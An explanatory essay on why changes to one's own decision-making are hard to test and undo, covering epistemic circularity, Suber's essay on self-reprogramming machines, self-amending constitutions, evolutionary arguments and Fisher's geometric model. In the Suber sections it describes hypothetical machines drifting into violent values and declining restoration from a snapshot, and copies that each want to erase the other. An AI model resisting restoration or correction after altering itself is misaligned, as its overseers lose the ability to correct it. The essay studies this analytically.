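# Changing One's Own Decision-Making: Why It Is Hard to Test and Hard to Undo

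## What is special about changing the faculty one decides with

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes, or chooses to have someone else make, to the processes by which it decides, learns or values. An agent is anything that picks actions based on what it observes, so the term covers both a person who takes a drug to alter their temperament and a computer program that rewrites its own instructions. Most everyday cases are mild: coffee sharpens attention for an hour or two, and years of schooling change how someone weighs an argument. Brain surgery and edits to a program's code can go deeper. Self-modification interests philosophers and computer scientists because, unlike changes to other things, it may alter the part the agent needs to judge whether the change helped and to undo it.

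A carpenter who buys a bad hammer soon sees the nails bend and can replace it, because the hammer hasn't changed the carpenter's judgement. Suppose instead that the carpenter's idea of a well-driven nail has changed, so that bent nails now look fine. The carpenter then sees no problem and has no reason to fix it.

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty epistemic circularity: defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. William Alston later argued that the circularity is unavoidable for basic faculties, because any check on the track record of eyesight relies at some point on looking. If he is right, everyone already lacks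 independent proof that their judgement is sound. Self-modification can add a further problem if it gives a person a positive reason to think their judgement is unsound. On one account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with such a reason to distrust a faculty loses the support for every belief that rests on it, and cannot restore that support by consulting the faculty again.

An arbitrary modification is one picked without reliable knowledge of its effects. It differs from a change that the agent chose by understanding or kept after selection, in which changed versions are scored and only some are kept. One line of argument holds that most arbitrary changes to a working mind do harm. If so, an agent that has just made one should doubt the faculty it changed.

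How serious a change is depends on what it affects. An agent that loses an ability, such as eyesight or speed at arithmetic, keeps its reasoning and its aims, and will usually notice the loss. Memory is an awkward case, because an agent with no record of how it used to perform has nothing to compare with. A change can also affect habits of reasoning, which are the ways an agent weighs evidence, risk and delay. Theorists often treat these habits as part of a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. Values determine which outcomes the agent counts as better, and formal work usually represents them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. A change can also affect the modifying faculty, which is whatever the agent uses to change itself, including to undo earlier changes. In a program this may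 be a routine that edits other routines, while in a person it is a looser mix of resolve, planning and willingness to see a doctor.

The faculty an agent uses to judge whether a change was good draws on its memory, reasoning and values, so a change aimed at any of these may also disturb its judgment.

### The judging loop and the repair loop

After changing the faculty one decides with, one uses the changed faculty both to judge the change (the judging loop) and to make the next change or repair the last one (the repair loop).

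Drinking is a human example of the judging loop, since alcohol acts on the brain a drinker uses to estimate how drunk they are. Köchling, Geis and colleagues (2021), in *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, gave beer and wine to 90 social drinkers on two days and asked them to come forward when they believed they had reached the legal driving limit, a breath alcohol level of 0.05%. Of those who thought they had just reached it, 39% were already past it on the first day and 53% on the second. The average guess at that point was close to right, so these figures partly reflect ordinary scatter around the limit. As people drank more, towards a ceiling of 0.11%, they underestimated their level by increasing amounts. Some of this would happen even with unimpaired judgement, because anyone who kept guessing 0.05% while their true level rose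 would be further and further off. The trial does show that drinkers' own estimates are unreliable, but because the control group drank as well, it cannot show whether alcohol impaired their judgement or they simply didn't know how to estimate their level.

A chess program might evaluate positions by adding up a value for each piece on the board, and be allowed to change those values. If it makes a bishop worth more than a queen, it will trade queens for bishops, and its score will go up after every trade. A check that uses the new values will find steady improvement, but a record of games won and lost would soon show that the program plays much worse.

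A change can obstruct its own repair even when judgement stays clear. A person dependent on alcohol may see what it is doing to them and want to stop, but stopping takes daily resolve against a craving that the drinking itself produced. For a program, repair can become impossible. Suppose a program repairs itself by running an editing routine, and an edit removes a parenthesis from that routine. Restoring that one character would fix the routine, but the program cannot do it because the code that inserts characters no longer runs.

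### Suber on deep self-modification

Both loops appear in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (Suber, 2002), an essay on the ethics of machines that reprogram themselves. Suber warned that a machine that made a small mistake in revising its own code could then be unable to understand the damage or undo it. Peter Suber, then a philosopher at Earlham College, was writing about imaginary future machines that would count as persons, with desires that experience could satisfy or frustrate. He asked whether people who care about such a machine may, for its own good, stop it from altering itself.

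Suber separates shallow changes from deep ones. Caffeine makes a shallow change. Knowing at a glance that there are two hundred objects, or believing whatever one wishes as soon as one wishes it, would require a deep change, if either is possible at all. Depth and precision vary independently. Brain surgery can go deep, but it is crude. A program that edits its own code can make deep changes with perfect precision, since it can alter one character and leave the rest alone, but it doesn't know which character to alter. Suber expects that people will eventually have exact tools and inexact knowledge too, because manipulating the components of a brain is easier than understanding brains. He thinks a machine could probably work out how to lengthen its attention span, but would have to learn to make funnier jokes by trial and error, which he considers about as hazardous as trial and error in brain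 surgery.

The power to make a precise edit can come before the knowledge of what it will do, because Suber's tool edits code, and a programmer can delete exactly one line of a large program with no idea what the program will then do. If the tool edited preferences directly, the power and the knowledge would probably come together, since preferences are intricate and anyone able to rewrite a particular one cleanly would already understand them rather well. The danger therefore depends on how directly the parts one can edit correspond to the traits one cares about. Suber sees no reason to think a machine's mind would be simpler than a human one, and he notes that far simpler programs already baffle the people who read them. He also considers the suggestion that a machine built as a network of connected units would degrade gracefully, so that small errors would do small harm, but he replies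 that such a machine could edit the commands that create and govern the network as well as the connections inside it.

Besides losing skills, a machine may end up with desires that it would at first have found despicable. Suber imagines one that sets out to become less narcissistic and more considerate, but emerges wanting to advance its own ends at other people's expense, even through violence. Another machine operates on itself to cure its migraines and comes out wanting to cultivate them, although they hurt as much as ever. Suber calls the general process "desire surfing": a machine pursuing desire A makes revisions whose side effect is desire B, then pursues B through revisions whose side effect is desire C. He sees no reason to think that the series must stop or that every desire along the way will be harmless.

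The machine with migraines still suffers, so it has at least some evidence that the operation failed. But the machine that has turned violent may see nothing wrong, because it has lost the values by which it would have judged the outcome bad.

Suber does not conclude that outsiders should prevent desire surfing when the machine consented to each step in advance and nobody else is harmed, because he thinks forbidding it would let earlier decisions constrain later ones that are just as competent. He points out that plenty of sane adults are glad to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. A note to the essay allows an exception. If the machine feels desire B only because of amateur surgery it performed under the influence of desire A, its consent to pursue B may rest on a mistake. This exception looks wider than its place in a note suggests, because many deep changes will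 be amateur surgery if tools arrive before knowledge.

Precise tools do not break the repair loop either. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Suber distinguishes a desire, such as the desire to drink, from a desire about that desire, such as the wish to stop wanting to drink. People find it hard to carry out such a wish. For a machine, the hard part would be finding the right lines of code, and changing them would then be nearly routine. But even if the cure were already written and the machine only had to press a button, it would not press it if it wanted to drink more than it wanted to stop. It might even edit out the wish to stop, if that wish made it feel guilty.

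### The clause that can amend itself

Law has a working example of a power to make changes that can also change itself. Many constitutions contain an amendment clause, which sets out how to amend the constitution, and lawmakers can often use the clause to amend the clause itself. In 1950 Alan Turing compared a learning machine, whose rules change as it learns, with the Constitution of the United States. Suber likens beings that cannot reprogram themselves to Canadians before 1982, who could not amend their own constitution and had to ask the British Parliament to do it.

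In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), Suber reports that 47 of the 50 American states had used their constitutions' amendment clauses to amend those same clauses, and that lawyers find the practice uncontroversial. Logicians have objected to it more. Alf Ross, a Danish jurist, treated a change of law as a deduction. One premise is the existing amendment rule, another is that lawmakers followed it, and the conclusion is that the new rule is valid. If the new rule is an amendment clause incompatible with the old one, the conclusion contradicts a premise and the deduction fails. Suber agrees that this is a contradiction but says it doesn't make the amendment unlawful, because legal validity depends on what people and officials accept.

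A distinction that Suber takes from the philosophers J. L. Mackie and H. L. A. Hart is more useful for thinking about minds. A continuing power can do anything at any time except irrevocably limit itself, while a self-embracing power can do that too. An agent with unrestricted access to its own code has a self-embracing power, so it can use that access to make sure it never changes its code again. Something similar seems to have happened in Pennsylvania. In *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Suber writes that the state's 1776 constitution was apparently the first in history with an explicit amendment clause, and that lawmakers apparently used that clause to make the 1790 constitution, which had none.

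The judging loop also has a legal counterpart. In the preface to *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), Suber observes that people's use or neglect of the power to amend a constitution is evidence of their consent to it only if the amending procedure is fair and neither too hard nor too easy. If an amendment made further amendment nearly impossible, the constitution might go unchanged for decades, and people would seem content with it even if they wanted to change it.

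The comparison with constitutions has a limit, because citizens and officials exist apart from the text of their constitution and can repair a legal system by means that its rules never authorised. Suber recounts that New Mexico's legislature proposed eight amendments in 1970, a year in which, on the attorney general's own reading, the constitution allowed none. The attorney general nevertheless doubted that a court would strike them down if the voters ratified them. Pennsylvania, too, has a later constitution today. A mind that has disabled its own modifying faculty cannot be repaired in this way unless somebody else is in a position to step in.

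### What a safe trial needs

An agent that wants to try out a change to its own decision-making without being trapped by it needs four things:

- a judge that the change does not touch;
- a measurement that would show the harm if there were any;
- a stored earlier state;
- a means of restoring that state which does not depend on the changed part.

A change is testable if a judge unimpaired by the change can detect its harms, before or after the agent makes it. It is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state and will do so if the change proves bad.

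The drinking trial met these needs easily. A breath meter's reading does not depend on what the drinker believes, and the supervisors could stop anyone who became disoriented or slurred their speech. The body becomes sober again unaided, whether or not the drinker wants it to, so nobody had to store the drinkers' sober state. Deep changes to a mind do not come with these safeguards. Even if an outside judge is available, it may measure the wrong thing. For example, a machine that has lost its patience could still pass every arithmetic test.

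A snapshot, a stored copy of an agent from before a change, is of little use if the changed agent is content and declines to be restored. Suber argues that imposing the snapshot on a machine that is still competent would override its consent to its new condition. He suggests that the machine write a "living will" beforehand, agreeing to restoration if the experiment goes wrong and stating clearly what would count as going wrong, or else that it set a time limit on the change. Trying the change on a copy leaves the original unaltered and able to judge the result, but the two may disagree. In Suber's example, the original, Hal 1.0, may want to erase the modified Hal 1.1, and Hal 1.1 may want to erase Hal 1.0.

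Evidence on how often self-modification does harm, and how often anyone can detect or undo it, comes partly from conceptual arguments, mathematical models and measurements of random change, and the formal theory of self-modifying agents. The rest comes from experiments on programs and language models that modify themselves, controlled trials on people, and case reports.

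## The argument that a mind's parts are tuned to one another

People who hold that most arbitrary changes to an evolved mind do harm usually give one of two arguments. The first is that natural selection has had a very long time to spread easy improvements, so an easy change that people still lack probably has a hidden drawback. The second is that the parts of a brain evolved together and depend on one another, so changing one makes the rest work under new conditions. Writers often treat these as one argument, although they rest on different premises and can even conflict.

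### Algernon's law

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) gave an early version of the argument from selection: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on the dangers of AI, was then a teenager who hoped that brain surgery could make people more intelligent. The law is named after Algernon, a mouse that gains intelligence through surgery and then loses it in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*.

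Yudkowsky reasoned that because the human brain had grown quickly and recently, its newest mechanisms should not yet depend on one another so heavily that any improvement to one would upset the others. A simple mutation that greatly raised intelligence could then have spread by natural selection. He concluded that, since people do not already carry such a mutation, it must have side effects that would have left their ancestors with fewer offspring overall, despite the extra intelligence.

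The law covers only simple changes, those that one or a few mutations could produce. Only a tiny fraction of possible brain designs have ever existed, so an excellent change that needs twenty mutations at once might never have occurred. Yudkowsky thought designers could combine changes that are harmful individually but beneficial together. He also thought a person might gladly accept a change that natural selection would reject, such as one that brings a remarkable gift for one kind of thinking but weakens several others. He compared the law to Murphy's law, which has exceptions but which every engineer should know. Years later he said he would rather call it a principle, or just refer people to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

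His own surgical plan shows how little such a designer might know. He proposed stimulating a part of the brain that produces one emotion, hoping that the abilities linked to that emotion would gain neurons. Other abilities would lose neurons, but he saw no way to predict which, and he expected to find out by trying. Even if the surgeon placed the electrode exactly, the modification would be arbitrary, much like the precise but uninformed edits that worried Suber.

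### Parts that selection tested only together

In 2009 Yudkowsky offered a different argument for why improving a human mind would be hard. In outline it has four steps:

1. Selection tested each part of the brain in combination with the other parts.
2. That testing made each part reliable in the conditions it met, and only sometimes in others.
3. A change to one part alters the conditions in which the others work, and can take them outside the range that selection tested.
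4. Outside that range, parts more often work worse than better.

It follows that most changes made without knowing how the parts depend on one another will do harm.

This is hard to reconcile with Algernon's law. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument requires the newer parts of the brain to be fairly independent, so that selection could have improved them one at a time, but his 2009 argument requires them to be closely dependent. The more tightly the parts depend on one another, the more likely a single change is to do harm, but the less we can infer from the absence of a given improvement, since selection may have needed several mutations at once to produce a good version.

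Selection did test the parts together, as the argument requires, but in many different combinations. Every child inherits a new mixture of two parents' genes, so a gene that built a good visual cortex only when combined with one exact set of other genes would soon have died out. Healthy brains also differ in size and proportions. Selection has therefore tested a range at least as wide as ordinary human variation, and the argument is weak against a change that stays within that range.

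Yudkowsky's main example of a brain outside the range was Williams syndrome, which occurs in people who lack a short stretch of chromosome 7. They are unusually sociable, and as children they often show no fear of strangers. Many talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and with simple problems about shapes. Yudkowsky took his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual in these people while the frontal lobes are close to normal, so signals from the front, including those that direct attention to people and words, prevail more often than they should. Someone who noticed that the frontal cortex expanded during human evolution and tried to enlarge it further might shift the balance between front and back in the same direction.

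Parts of this example are wrong or disputed. Most people with Williams syndrome start talking late, although Yudkowsky wrote that they often speak early. Their fluent speech also contains more grammatical errors than a casual listener notices. The missing stretch of DNA contains about two dozen genes, several of them active in the brain, so the sociability may come from losing those genes rather than from competition between brain regions. Anatomists also disagree about whether the human frontal cortex is especially large for a brain of its size. One genetic accident can clearly change a mind in several directions at once, but the syndrome is weak evidence about what enlarging the frontal cortex would do.

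Yudkowsky also pointed to psychosis, in which an ordinary student may suddenly become convinced that everyone around him belongs to a conspiracy. The leading explanations involve an imbalance in chemical messengers such as dopamine and glutamate. Because researchers had found the imbalance hard to identify, Yudkowsky concluded that it must be slight, and that the brain therefore tolerates very little disturbance. That does not follow, because a large cause may also be hard to find if it is in an unexpected place or differs from patient to patient. His stronger point was that drugs, tumours and lack of sleep can all bring on psychosis. Quite different disturbances can evidently cause the same kind of failure in a brain.

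Biologists can fairly object that living systems are robust. Bodies keep their temperature and blood sugar steady, and many people regain lost abilities after a stroke as other parts of the brain take over. Bodies are also modular, so a transplanted kidney can work in a stranger. But a kidney exchanges fluids with the rest of the body through a few vessels, whereas a region of cortex has connections to many other regions. Robustness is also strongest against disturbances that ancestors met repeatedly, such as cold, hunger and minor injury. Even so, the objection weakens the fourth step, because many arbitrary changes will have little effect on a brain that counteracts disturbances. Such a brain will also resist deliberate improvements for the same reason. Finding out what share of changes do harm and what share do nothing requires measurement, which biologists have done for mutations.

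Any robustness a brain has may run out as changes accumulate. Yudkowsky imagined a person who makes a series of changes to their brain, each moving it further from the conditions it evolved in. The first change may work and the sixth may fail because the earlier ones have used up the brain's capacity to adapt. If he is right, a run of successful changes is poor evidence that the next one is safe. However, he thought that a program built from clean, separate modules might improve itself many times over.

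If imbalance is the danger, changing every part of the brain in proportion should be safer, but even that preserves some ratios and alters others. If every neuron sped up by the same factor, the brain's timing would no longer match that of muscles and falling objects. This matters partly because the brain uses the interval between two events to learn whether one causes the other. If neurons were added everywhere in the same proportion, the brain would be larger and signals would take longer to cross it. A simulated brain in a simulated world is an exception, because if both run twice as fast, nothing inside the simulation changes.

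### One change that requires many others

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Changing Emotions*, illustrated the same difficulty with an imagined man who wants to spend a week as a woman, in brain as well as body, and who has any technology he likes. The new body alone would require new maps of touch and movement in his brain, and if he had mastered a martial art, he would have to relearn it. If nothing else changed, he would keep his old attractions and habits of mind. Changing those too would mean rearranging much of his brain. His memories would then be a problem, because Yudkowsky describes a memory as a recorded pattern of activity in brain circuits, and those circuits would no longer exist in their old form.

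Keeping the old circuits beside the new ones could let the person still make sense of their past, but a brain with both sets would be a design that has never undergone natural selection. Making the change gradually has the same problem, because the intermediate stages would also be untested, and a designer would have to make each of them stable.

A reader who had transitioned from male to female raised a good objection to the example. She said Yudkowsky had assumed that gendered behaviour is wired into the brain, when much of it may be social, and she compared a change of gender identity to a change of religion. Another reader suggested giving a person the new body and hormones and letting the brain adjust by itself, which might be close enough to what most people have in mind. People who transition keep their memories without anyone redesigning their brains. The number of further changes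 a given change requires therefore has to be investigated trait by trait, and a brain that can learn will make some of them unaided. Yudkowsky's point holds best for traits that depend on many circuits and that learning cannot easily change.

Like Suber's altered machines, the man might not want to change back after the week, so Yudkowsky ranked emotions among the most dangerous things to alter. He thought some changes to human emotions would be good, but that replacing them at random would probably make things worse on average.

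### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Algernon's law is a generalisation, so it is of limited help to someone deciding about one particular drug. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned it into a question about a single proposal: if the change would be an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, changed "enhancement" to "beneficial enhancement". The added word matters because they count anything that lifts a bodily or mental function above its normal healthy range as an enhancement, even a change nobody would want, such as sweat glands that produce more sweat than normal.

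A common complaint about arguments of this kind is that selection favoured people who had many surviving children in a hunter-gatherer band where food was often short. Most people no longer live that way, and few want only to have as many children as possible. Bostrom and colleagues accept the complaint and build it into the three classes of answer that can meet the challenge:

- *Altered trade-offs.* The trait used to cost more than it was worth, but conditions have changed. Food is plentiful in rich countries, for example, and reading matters more than watching for predators.
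- *Evolutionary incapacity.* The trait would have helped, but selection could not produce it or has not had time to.
- *Value discordance.* The trait reduces the number of surviving offspring, but people want it anyway. Contraception is the plainest case.

The second class includes traits that no organism could grow, such as a titanium skeleton. It also includes local optima, designs that any small change would make worse even though a larger change would improve them. The human appendix may be one. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one is more prone to infection, so selection may be unable to remove it by gradually shrinking it.

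Selection can also be slow. If a variant raises fitness by 0.1% and starts out in one of every 10,000 copies of a gene, its odds must rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1 for it to make up half of all copies. That takes about ln(9,999)/*s* generations, where *s* is the advantage per generation. With *s* = 0.001, this is roughly 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure but call the variant recessive, which seems to be a slip. The calculation fits a variant that helps in a single copy; a recessive one would spread far more slowly while it was rare, because hardly anyone would inherit two copies.

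### A memory pill, class by class

Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's question as a reason to be wary of drugs that raise acetylcholine, a chemical messenger involved in memory. If more acetylcholine had no drawback, why does the brain not already make more? The drug might fill up a limited memory store or make people forget something else. Doctors prescribe such drugs for Alzheimer's disease, but those patients have lost many of the cells that produce acetylcholine, so any benefit to them is weak evidence that the drugs would help healthy people. Repairing a fault is different from exceeding the normal range, because a damaged part's poor performance needs no evolutionary explanation.

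Suppose, then, that a healthy person wants to take a pill that appears to improve long-term memory. The trade-off that kept evolution from improving memory further might have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so if the pill works by making brain cells burn more sugar, our ancestors would have needed more food when food was scarce, while a modern user can eat a little more. But if the drawback of remembering more is a clutter of useless detail, plentiful food does nothing to reduce it. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

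An appeal to evolutionary incapacity looks less promising. Human cells may be unable to make the molecule in the pill, but selection might have achieved the same effect by other means, such as a mutation that raised the brain's own supply of acetylcholine. The appeal would be stronger for a silicon memory chip, since no organism could grow one.

The remaining explanation is value discordance, which requires the user to name some way in which a better memory would have reduced the number of surviving offspring, and then decide whether that effect is acceptable. For example, the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories, also turned out to be more sensitive to pain, which a person might or might not accept in exchange for a better memory. If nobody can suggest any such effect, Bostrom and colleagues advise wariness, because the unknown drawback could be a side effect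 that appears only after years, or a decline too subtle for anyone to detect or trace to the pill. They consider one good explanation enough to remove the special reason for suspicion, but admit that a second, unknown reason may remain.

Brain size shows how the challenge differs from Yudkowsky's argument about parts. Bostrom and colleagues provisionally support a treatment that would moderately increase brain growth before birth. Larger brains go with somewhat higher cognitive ability (a correlation of about 0.4), and two of their main disadvantages have shrunk. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of the body's energy use, which matters less when food is plentiful, and caesarean delivery has loosened the limit that the birth canal set on the size of a baby's head. Their position is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning about enlarging the frontal cortex. Knowing why our ancestors did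 not have bigger brains removes one reason to expect harm, but we still would not know whether the parts of a bigger brain would stay in balance. Moderate growth of the whole brain, within the range that healthy people already span, is also a much milder change than enlarging one region beyond that range.

### Can the challenge be answered too easily?

The bioethicists Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge assumes evolution produces optimal designs, which it often does not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their three classes list the ways it fails to. They add that overrating evolution would make the challenge raise too many alarms, which would make a green light more reassuring. This seems right, although false alarms do harm when they put people off a useful treatment. The reply does not address another source of error, which is that a green light depends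 on a story about why our ancestors lacked some trait, and such stories are easy to invent and hard to check.

*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, applies the challenge to techniques of thinking. It finds that statistics and controlled experiments pass, because conditions have changed since people lived as hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers who heard that a lion had eaten someone probably had a lion nearby, so it made sense for them to judge a danger by how easily an example came to mind. Someone who sees a shark attack on the news today may live hundreds of miles from the nearest shark. A band of 50 people also could not run a trial with 1,000 subjects, and would have gained little from one without a way to share the results widely.

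The essay at first also gave an example of a technique that should fail. The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches such techniques, had tried to improve people's probability estimates by asking how surprised they would be by each possible answer, but found no improvement. The essay argued that this was to be expected, because people would have evolved to use imagined surprise automatically if it held useful information. A reader pointed out that hardly any of our ancestors died from getting a numerical probability wrong, so natural selection would have done little to make people good at it. The writer agreed and withdrew the example. The technique had still failed in the experiment, but the challenge no longer seemed to rule out improving it.

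Other readers applied the classes to further cases. One suggested that writing things down meets the challenge through evolutionary incapacity, since people could not have evolved erasable skin and ink glands in their fingers. Another had at first distrusted hormone supplements for men in their sixties, then reflected that there had been little selection for strength at that age. A reader who had written much of a thesis on the challenge objected to the whole method because it considers a trait's history and ignores how the trait works. Scientists should prefer the mechanism where they know it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a full understanding of the biology would make their question unnecessary, and until then they offer it as a supplement to clinical trials.

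Techniques of thinking are also a gentler kind of self-modification than drugs or surgery, because most of them do not alter the brain's machinery and a person can usually drop one that does not work. Yudkowsky did not mean his law to cover them, because he distinguished between changing a mind's contents and changing its hardware, and the law was only about hardware.

### A presumption that evidence can outweigh

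The arguments from selection and from the fit between parts support a presumption against improvements that nobody can explain. They do not prove that every change fails or show how many do. Repeated safe use, or good results in animals whose biology is close enough to ours, can outweigh the presumption. A convincing account of why people lack the trait can weaken it. The presumption is strongest for a large change to one part of the brain when nobody understands how that part connects to the rest, and weakest for a small change that leaves a person within the normal human range.

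The presumption also affects how long a trial should last, because a short trial would miss problems that develop slowly. Yudkowsky imagined people who test changes on copies of themselves and restore a backup when something goes wrong. He warned that some forms of madness might take time to appear, and that a person whose goals shifted only slightly with each change might never notice.

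## How often random changes help: a model and measurements

The evolutionary arguments are reasons to expect harm from an unexplained change to a mind, but they don't include an estimate of how often harm occurs. A simple model from 1930 provides a way to estimate this. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, wanted to know whether complex organisms adapt by large steps or small ones, so he calculated how likely a random mutation is to be an improvement. His geometry doesn't depend on anything specific to living things, so it applies at least roughly to any system with many adjustable parts and a best setting for them.

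### Fisher's geometric model

The model describes an organism by *n* traits, each a number such as leg length or body temperature. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. One point is the optimum, the best combination of traits, and organisms closer to it are fitter. Suppose an organism is at distance *d* from the optimum and a mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. The mutation helps if the organism ends up less than *d* from the optimum.

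Whether it does depends on the angle of the step. Let *u* be the cosine of the angle between the step and the direct line to the optimum, so that *u* is 1 for a step straight at the optimum, 0 for a step at right angles and −1 for a step directly away. By the law of cosines, the new squared distance is

*d*² − 2*dru* + *r*².

The step helps if this is smaller than *d*². Cancelling *d*² and dividing by 2*dr* turns the condition into *u* > *r*/2*d*.

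The next thing to find is how large *u* tends to be. A direction in *n* dimensions has *n* components whose squares add up to 1. If the direction is random, no component is special, so each squared component averages 1/*n*. Since *u* is the component along the line to the optimum, it averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. With many traits, it also follows the normal distribution closely. To help, a random step must therefore beat the average by *r*/2*d* divided by 1/√*n*, or *r*√*n*/2*d* standard deviations, and the chance of that is about

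1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give an equivalent formula for large *n*.

| Traits (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Step (*r*) | *r*√*n*/2*d* | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 48% |
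| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.3% |

In the expression for the new squared distance, the term 2*dru* is the gain or loss from moving along the line to the optimum, and it averages zero for random steps. The term *r*² is added whatever the direction of the step. Doubling the size of a step doubles the possible gain but quadruples *r*², which is why large steps so rarely help. Having more traits also makes a step less likely to help, because a random step in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the line to the optimum. With 100 traits, a typical step covers only about a tenth of its length along that line. With three traits, the exact chance that a step helps is (1 − *r*/2*d*)/2, so a step of 0.4 from a distance of 1 helps 40% of the time, compared with 2.3% for 100 traits.

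For a tiny step, the *r*² term is negligible next to the gain or loss, so whether the step helps depends only on whether it points towards the optimum or away from it. The chance that it helps therefore approaches one half as the step shrinks, but never exceeds it.

Tiny steps also do little good when they succeed. A step of 0.1 from a distance of 1, with *u* one standard deviation better than average, shortens the distance to about 0.995. An agent testing such a change on itself would need a very precise test to notice the improvement. A related problem occurs in evolution, where mutations with a slight advantage often die out by chance before they can spread. Motoo Kimura and other later biologists concluded that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

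Fisher's conclusions depend on strong assumptions. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two: there is a single best combination of traits, and a given mutation always moves the organism in the same direction by the same amount. Fisher also assumed that a step in any direction from the optimum is equally bad. If there are several good combinations with poor ones between them, an organism can get stuck at a local optimum.

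Changes that each help on their own can do harm together, even when there is only one optimum. Suppose a trait is 1 unit below its best value and two mutations each raise it by 1.5. Either mutation alone leaves the trait 0.5 units from the best value, but both together leave it 2 units away, worse than at the start. Hwang and colleagues describe this kind of overshooting as one of two ways in which a mutation can be helpful or harmful depending on the other mutations present.

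Fisher assumed that every mutation disturbs every trait, but many organisms and programs consist of modules. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* includes a version of the model in which each mutation affects the traits of only one module, and the share of helpful mutations depends on how well that module already performs. Under the formula, confining a change to one module improves the odds that it helps only if that module is doing worse than the rest. Suppose 100 traits at a total distance of 1 from the optimum are divided into four modules of 25, with the shortfall spread evenly. Within each module √*n* is half as large, but so is the distance to the optimum, so *r*√*n*/2*d* stays the same. The formula therefore gives only limited support to Yudkowsky's idea that a cleanly modular program could improve itself many times over.

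### Mutations in a virus and an enzyme

Biologists can now measure the effects of thousands of mutations at once. In *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*, Dolan, Taguwa and colleagues (2021) grew dengue virus in human liver-cancer cells and, separately, in mosquito cells, moving it to fresh cells over nine rounds. They tracked variants with a sequencing method accurate enough to find some that occurred in fewer than one genome in 60,000. A variant that copies itself as well as the original accumulates only as fast as mutation creates it. Harmful variants stay rarer than that and helpful ones become more common, so the team could estimate each variant's effect from its frequency.

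There are 32,166 possible single-letter changes to the virus's genome. Between 8% and 12% of them were lethal, 25–28% were significantly harmful and only 0.5–1.5% were significantly beneficial. The team could not distinguish the rest, around three-fifths of the total, from neutral changes, though some probably have effects too small for the experiment to detect.

Each time the virus copied itself, it had a 40–50% chance of picking up a harmful mutation and a 0.2–0.3% chance of picking up a helpful one. It still adapted, although the average virus was less fit than the original for the first four or five rounds. After that, the few helpful variants had multiplied enough to outweigh the damage. The harmful mutations were largely the same in mosquito and human cells, but the helpful ones mostly differed. For instance, losing a sugar molecule from the virus's outer protein helped only in mosquito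 cells.

In an experiment on a single enzyme, a much larger share of changes were harmful. The enzyme attaches chemical tags to a certain DNA sequence, which stops a second enzyme from cutting the DNA there. In *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift*, Rockah-Shmuel, Tóth-Petróczy and Tawfik (2015) mutated the tagging enzyme's gene at random and put the mutated copies into bacteria on small rings of DNA. They exposed the rings to the cutting enzyme, which destroyed any ring whose gene no longer made a working tagging enzyme. They repeated this for 17 rounds.

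Of the 1,957 single-letter changes that swap one amino acid in the enzyme for another, about 67% were harmful, or about 83% if those that disappeared slowly are included. Around 2% were beneficial. The dengue figures are lower partly because they include changes that don't alter the virus's proteins.

Other laboratories have often found that proteins tolerate most substitutions. Rockah-Shmuel and colleagues attribute the difference to the usual practice of testing one mutation, or a few, in an otherwise intact protein. An intact protein often has some slack, so a mutation can weaken it without stopping it from working, but the slack runs out as mutations accumulate. One mutation inserted a stop signal, which normally cuts a protein short, about halfway along the gene. The mutation's relative fitness, where 1 means no effect, was 0.74 after three rounds, 0.47 after seven and 0.24 after seventeen.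 This is direct evidence, at least for an enzyme, for Yudkowsky's warning that a series of apparently harmless changes can use up a system's capacity to absorb more. Most of the beneficial mutations probably worked by making the protein more stable, which compensated for damage from other mutations.

The enzyme is a severe case. In *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review of laboratory work, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) conclude that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and only a small fraction are beneficial. They stress that the proportions shift with the environment and with the other mutations an organism carries. The average mutation also tends to have a worse effect in a fitter organism, much as we would expect from Fisher's model.

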